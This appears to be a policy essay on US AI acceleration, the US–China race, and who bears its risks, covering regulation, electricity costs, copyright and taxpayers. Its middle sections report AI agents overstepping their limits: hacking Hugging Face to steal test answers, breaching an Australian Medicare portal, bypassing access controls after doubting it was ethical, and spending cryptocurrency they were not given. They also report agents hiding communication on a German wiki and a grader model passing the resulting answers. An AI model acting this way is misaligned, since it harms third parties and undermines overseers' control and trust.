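Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation, because companies invest more confidently when they know what the government expects. He cites a review of research on environmental regulation, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is evidence against the idea that rules always slow industries down, but a carmaker that has to reduce pollution is in a different position from an AI company that has to wait for permission to train a model.

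China's response could speed up progress too. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them without retraining all their weights. American companies can use such methods when Chinese researchers publish them. But many of these methods make models cheaper to run or adapt and do little to make the best models more capable. The response also can't be attributed to Trump's turn towards acceleration, because Biden introduced the controls.

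If American talk of a race persuaded Beijing to start a crash programme, Chinese companies might reach transformative AI much sooner. To reach it first, they would still have to overcome a large shortage of compute. By the formula, a ninefold advantage in compute is worth about eight months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The two estimates are similar, but this may be partly a coincidence, because Chinese companies also learn from American models and nobody uses all of a country's chips to train one model.

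### Why progress beat the forecasts

AI progressed faster in 2025 and 2026 than most people had predicted. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

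AI progress had already sped up before Trump returned to office, so the new policies don't explain the initial acceleration. Epoch AI found that its index of capabilities began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, began growing about 40 per cent faster that October. Ho and colleagues also found that the pace nearly doubled from April 2024. Their method often detects accelerations that aren't there, with an average false alarm rate of 38 per cent on simulated data, but METR's separate measure makes a false alarm less likely.

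Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the faster pace mainly to reasoning models such as o1 and R1. The first appeared in September 2024, while Biden was still president. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend would have underestimated progress even if Trump had left every policy unchanged.

One measure of AI progress sped up after the shift. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Improvement on tests of the models' abilities has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers don't agree on why. If larger data centres contributed to the speedup, companies had almost certainly begun building them before the July 2025 permitting order.

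Chinese models are a useful comparison because their developers gained nothing from American permits or tax deductions. If those policies had greatly accelerated American companies, the gap between the two countries should have widened. Instead, Chinese companies stayed within months of the frontier. The comparison is imperfect because faster American progress would also have helped Chinese companies to some extent. A better test will come in late 2027 and 2028, when companies may begin using the first large data centres they would not have built without federal help.

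## Who bears the risks of moving faster?

A policy that brings transformative AI only a few weeks closer can still leave people worse off, because it may change how careful companies are or who bears the consequences of their mistakes. The policy increases risk if it makes harm more likely or more severe, and shifts risk if it means someone else suffers the harm or pays for it.

Moving faster can increase a risk or shift it onto other people. If an AI company cancels a month of safety tests and releases a model with a flaw the tests would have caught, it has increased the risk, whoever pays for the damage. Risk can shift when a utility builds a $500 million power line for a data centre that may never open. The data centre is equally likely to fail whoever pays for the line. If the developer has to pay regardless, its investors carry the risk, but if it can cancel without paying, the utility's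 other customers pay through their bills.

Shifting a risk to others can also increase it. For example, a developer that can withdraw without paying has little reason to request only the power it needs.

### The public

Trump's repeal of the 2023 order ended the federal reporting requirement for frontier models, and the testing system he set up in June 2026 is voluntary, so the public depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI disclosed a lot in 2026, but usually after a long delay.

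In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

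An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

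OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the breach and another four weeks to report it, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. The Australian agency took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, describes officials as furious about the delay.

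*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent questioned in its written reasoning whether it was ethical to get around a government website's access controls, then did so and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another AI model that OpenAI used to grade the work marked some of the resulting answers correct. In a separate case, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it.

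It isn't clear that any American law required OpenAI to report these incidents. A California emergency official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, whose definition of a critical incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks it is also unclear whether such incidents would have to be reported under the New York and Illinois laws, which don't take effect until 2027. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

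Biden's reporting rules might not have prevented any of this. They mainly covered training plans, security and test results, and OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare breach before finding it. But the rule Biden's officials had proposed would have let them ask how OpenAI was containing its internal agents and expect an answer within 30 days.

Supporters of a voluntary system can reply that OpenAI published these cases without a legal order and then fixed some of the problems. Forlini reports that OpenAI made two useful changes: it blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and it extended its monitoring. But a voluntary system works much less well with a company that would rather not disclose such cases. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments.

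*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate too early, they may be stuck with bad rules, but if they wait, people may get hurt. Requiring companies to report incidents is a way out that doesn't impose much of a burden, and it lets officials learn what is going wrong before they decide what to ban.

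### Residents of states whose laws are blocked

When the federal government blocks a state law, the state's residents still face the risk that their legislators had tried to reduce. In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets users sue if a violation harms them. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate had rejected that summer would probably have stopped the state from enforcing the law.

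A bereaved family could still have sued under ordinary negligence or product liability law, which the moratorium did not affect. But the family would have had to persuade a court that the company owed the user that kind of care, a duty that SB 243 makes explicit. Much of the burden of legal uncertainty would have shifted from the company to the family.

There is little evidence that preemption has hurt anyone so far, because the moratorium failed and Trump's task force has not stopped the main frontier laws. Its defenders fairly point out that the existing system protects a teenager in California better than one in a state without a similar law. A good federal law would protect both, but Congress hasn't passed one, so blocking state laws now would leave both with less protection.

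### Electricity customers and neighbours

Data centres have raised electricity bills most clearly in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available when demand peaks. All the winning plants in an area get the same price, so extra demand from data centres can raise what everyone pays for the whole supply.

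The price for the year beginning in June 2025 was $269.92 per megawatt per day, more than nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the total cost to existing and expected data centres. That $9.3 billion is about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it.

PJM held the auction in July 2024, before Trump's permitting order, so the order did not cause that increase. It could raise later prices if it brings data centres onto the grid faster than power plants, or lower them if it brings power plants on faster. His energy emergency has had a more direct cost. By the end of September 2025, the Michigan coal plant that the Energy Department had ordered to stay open had cost about $80 million more to run than it earned. Federal regulators let its owner recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest.

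New data centres don't always raise electricity bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. Utilities there could spread the fixed costs of their lines and plants over more sales. This works while a grid has spare capacity, and PJM had less and less of it.

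The administration also replies that technology companies will pay, and in March 2026 several of them signed a pledge at the White House to cover the cost of the power their data centres need. The pledge is welcome, but state regulators usually decide who pays, and a binding contract protects customers better than a pledge does.

The terms on which utilities supply data centres can greatly affect how much power developers request. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff that makes new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have been real ones that needed cheaper terms, but many developers had apparently been reserving power they weren't sure they would use.

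People living near data centres can also bear health risks. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in south Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. It ran gas turbines there without air permits rather than wait for a larger grid connection. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35, and in July 2025 the county approved 15.

Evidence about the harm is mixed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79 per cent near the site. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous pollution, but they didn't measure ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. Supporters point to new jobs and tax revenue, but most of those benefits are spread across the whole city, while people in Boxtown breathe more of the exhaust.

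xAI's turbines predate Trump's return, so his policies did not put them there. But he has told agencies to speed up air permits, which may give neighbours less time to object to similar projects. Many have found other ways to object. In November 2025, Georgia voters angry about their bills replaced two Republican utility regulators with Democrats. By late 2026 Lordstown had banned new data centres and Texas had stopped approving them for a time, which suggests that making local people pay for faster construction can eventually slow it down.

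### Authors

OpenAI and Trump both cited China when arguing that AI companies should not have to pay for all the copyrighted works they train on. If courts or Congress accept this argument, authors will bear a cost of the race by supplying valuable material without payment, sometimes to systems that compete with their work.

Courts have accepted part of the companies' case without relying on China. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge found for Meta in a similar case because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He warned that AI companies would often lose if authors could show that a flood of generated books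 was reducing their sales.

The settlement is a rough test of OpenAI's claim that the race depends on fair use. It cost Anthropic about as much as two weeks of computing power at its late 2026 rate of spending, and Anthropic still had some of the best models in the world. Paying for everything on the internet would be much more expensive, and finding the owners of millions of works might take years. Those problems are a good argument for simple collective licences, which musicians have used for a century, but they don't justify paying nothing.

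Companies also say that authors, like everyone else, will benefit from better AI. Many will, but a novelist whose sales fall can't expect those benefits to make up for the lost income.

### Taxpayers

If the government guarantees a company's loans, taxpayers repay the lender when the company can't. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data centre, and a federal guarantee reduces its interest rate from 9 to 5 per cent. The developer saves $400 million a year, and its shareholders keep any profit. If the developer fails and the lender can sell the buildings and chips for only $3 billion, taxpayers lose $7 billion.

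OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for such loans in November 2025, but quickly withdrew the idea. Sam Altman then said the company didn't want guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks ruled out a bailout for AI. The government has lent money for related power projects, including $1 billion that month to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. Taxpayers have not yet lost large sums from these policies.

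Defenders of public lending can point out that the Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 and got it back early, with interest. But another of the department's loan programmes lost about half a billion dollars on the solar company Solyndra. Lending for a reactor is safer than lending for chips, because a reactor can sell electricity to anyone for decades, while a chip loses much of its value within a few years.

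Taxpayers may carry some risk even without a formal guarantee. The industry is spending almost $1 trillion a year, much of it borrowed, so a future government might rescue a failing AI company to avoid a recession or losing ground to China.

### Other countries

One of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Australian government computers, though Australians had no say in whether OpenAI's developers should have to report on such agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents using the German site as a message board, which OpenAI didn't disclose for weeks. The damage in both cases seems small, but they show how easily the effects of American testing can cross borders.

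American officials have also discouraged other governments from regulating AI. Abiri describes pressure on allies to loosen their rules, and at the 2025 Paris summit the United States declined to sign a joint declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The administration replies that allies will get better and cheaper technology and can still regulate what companies sell in their own countries. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. But the agent that hacked Medicare was not on sale in Australia or anywhere else, so ordinary product rules would have helped little.

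Foreign governments can create similar risks when they test the models. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during its tests, some of them aimed at real people. Government testing is still worthwhile, but it needs careful containment too.

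A military race could endanger people everywhere. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, especially if they thought they were falling behind. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to make sure it could retaliate after an attack. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could enter a crisis, each believing it was stronger.

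### How a race can raise risk without moving the date

A company's progress often depends on when it gets chips, electricity or new ideas. If the chips for its next model arrive in June, cancelling a safety review in April won't make training start sooner. The company may cancel the review anyway, to put its staff on other work or because it fears that a rival has done so. Even when skipping tests saves time, both sides can do it. If each skips a month of tests, neither gains on the other, and the public gets less carefully tested models a month earlier.

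*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the losing team, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds that success. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

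If the United States has a capability of 0.9 and China 0.6, both know this, and enmity is full, China loses nothing by dropping every precaution to reach its maximum score of 0.6. The United States can then be sure of winning only if its safety level is at most 0.3, because 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At that level, it builds the AI first but has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If China weren't competing, the United States would choose full safety and still be first.

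In this version, the leader's safety level always equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*, where a high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The average lead between two teams is *µ*/3, so for *µ* up to 1:

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ*/3

At *µ* = 1, that is two in three. The table shows how the result changes with each assumption.

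| Case, with *µ* = 1 unless stated | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, capabilities known | 67% |
| The same, but with half the enmity | 42% |
| The same as the top row, but with five teams | 83% |
| The same as the top row, but no team knows any capability, even its own | 50% |
| The same as the top row, but with *µ* = 2 | 42% |

When the teams' capabilities are known, the most capable team always wins in the model, so the race changes only how safe that team's AI is. The model ranks the teams but doesn't include how long they take to build AI. It therefore shows that a race can greatly increase the risk without changing who wins, but not that a race leaves the completion date unchanged.

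Some of its assumptions fit the United States and China fairly well. Both countries would suffer if someone lost control of a very powerful AI or released an engineered virus. Their governments also distrust each other, and companies can often save some time or money by taking fewer precautions.

Full enmity does not describe the US–China race well, since most Americans would surely prefer a working Chinese AGI to a catastrophe that killed them. If enmity were half as strong, the United States in the earlier example could choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The two governments' talks on AI could help reduce enmity, though so far they have agreed on little in writing.

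The assumption of one team per country is even less realistic. Several American companies compete with each other at least as hard as they compete with China, so a dangerous race would continue among them even if they defeated every Chinese company. In the model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent.

Capabilities aren't fully known, because companies keep their strongest AI systems private. In the race model, disaster is less likely when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, but false beliefs can make it more likely. If the United States leads by 0.5 but thinks it leads by only 0.1, it will cut its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster will rise from 50 to 90 per cent. An exaggerated story about a Chinese crash programme could therefore be dangerous even if China never races.

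The model also supports part of the argument for racing. A longer lead makes the leader safer, which is why Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to keep chips from China. But the lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, as the teams in the model do. An American company may instead use it to try to beat another American company.

### Abiri's three premises

Abiri calls the argument for giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three premises, all of which he thinks are false: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than the lost safeguards would have.

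He is mostly right that leads don't last long. China stayed within months of the United States even though it had about a tenth of the computing power and attracted $9.3 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. Ideas spread through published research and people changing jobs.

Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap between American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but scores converge when the best models get close to full marks. A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

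Abiri shows that good regulators can be fast. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40 per cent for firms that tested products under its supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after companies began paying fees for reviews. But even 9.9 months is longer than many estimates of the American lead in AI. Abiri also mentions that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, which is good evidence against the view that Chinese companies face no rules but also shows that rules can cause serious delays.

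Abiri accepts that bad rules slow companies down, and he blames the Dodd-Frank banking law for more than $50 billion a year in extra costs. The premise that regulation slows companies is therefore plausible for a strict licensing system, but very weak for the duties Trump repealed, which would have taken the whole industry a few thousand hours a year.

The security premise is the most important, because a short lead might still be worth having if it made people much safer. Abiri argues that it makes them less safe. He expects poorly regulated models to help first with disinformation and cyberattacks, then with biological weapons, and eventually to escape human control. OpenAI's incidents partly support the worries about cyberattacks and loss of control, since its agents attacked real computers without permission. However, the attacks did limited damage, and regulation might not have stopped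 them.

The best evidence on the other side is also from 2026. Before others had a similar model, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that those partners could find and fix weaknesses in their software. If a developer had released an open model with the same abilities first, defenders would have had no head start. Being first made people safer in this case, but only because Anthropic also limited access to the model.

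### When falling behind is the danger

The best argument for accepting some extra risk at home is that falling behind China is also risky. American precautions wouldn't protect anyone from dangerous AI that a less careful country built first. If China took the lead with worse precautions, Americans would bear the risk without any say over Beijing's safety rules. Even if China's AI worked perfectly, they might have to live under the influence of a much stronger dictatorship.

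How much risk moving faster adds depends on how careless the rival is and how much caution reduces the chance of leading. Suppose the United States would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it led carefully and a 20 per cent chance if it led hurriedly, while China would have a 30 per cent chance if it led. If hurrying gives the United States a 90 per cent chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30, or 21 per cent. Caution is safer unless it reduces the American chance of leading below 45 per cent. If China's chance of causing a disaster were 60 per cent, caution would be safer only if the United States kept at least a 72 per cent chance of leading.

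These numbers are invented, but they show why the same argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a reporting rule. The United States could easily lose its lead during a year-long pause, but not because of a few thousand hours of paperwork, so even someone who thinks China is very careless has little reason to oppose a reporting rule on those grounds.

It is hard to know how careless China would be. Chinese companies must complete security assessments before releasing chatbots to the public, yet DeepSeek's R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons. The comparison also depends on how careful American companies are. In September 2026, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior,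 vows transparency*.
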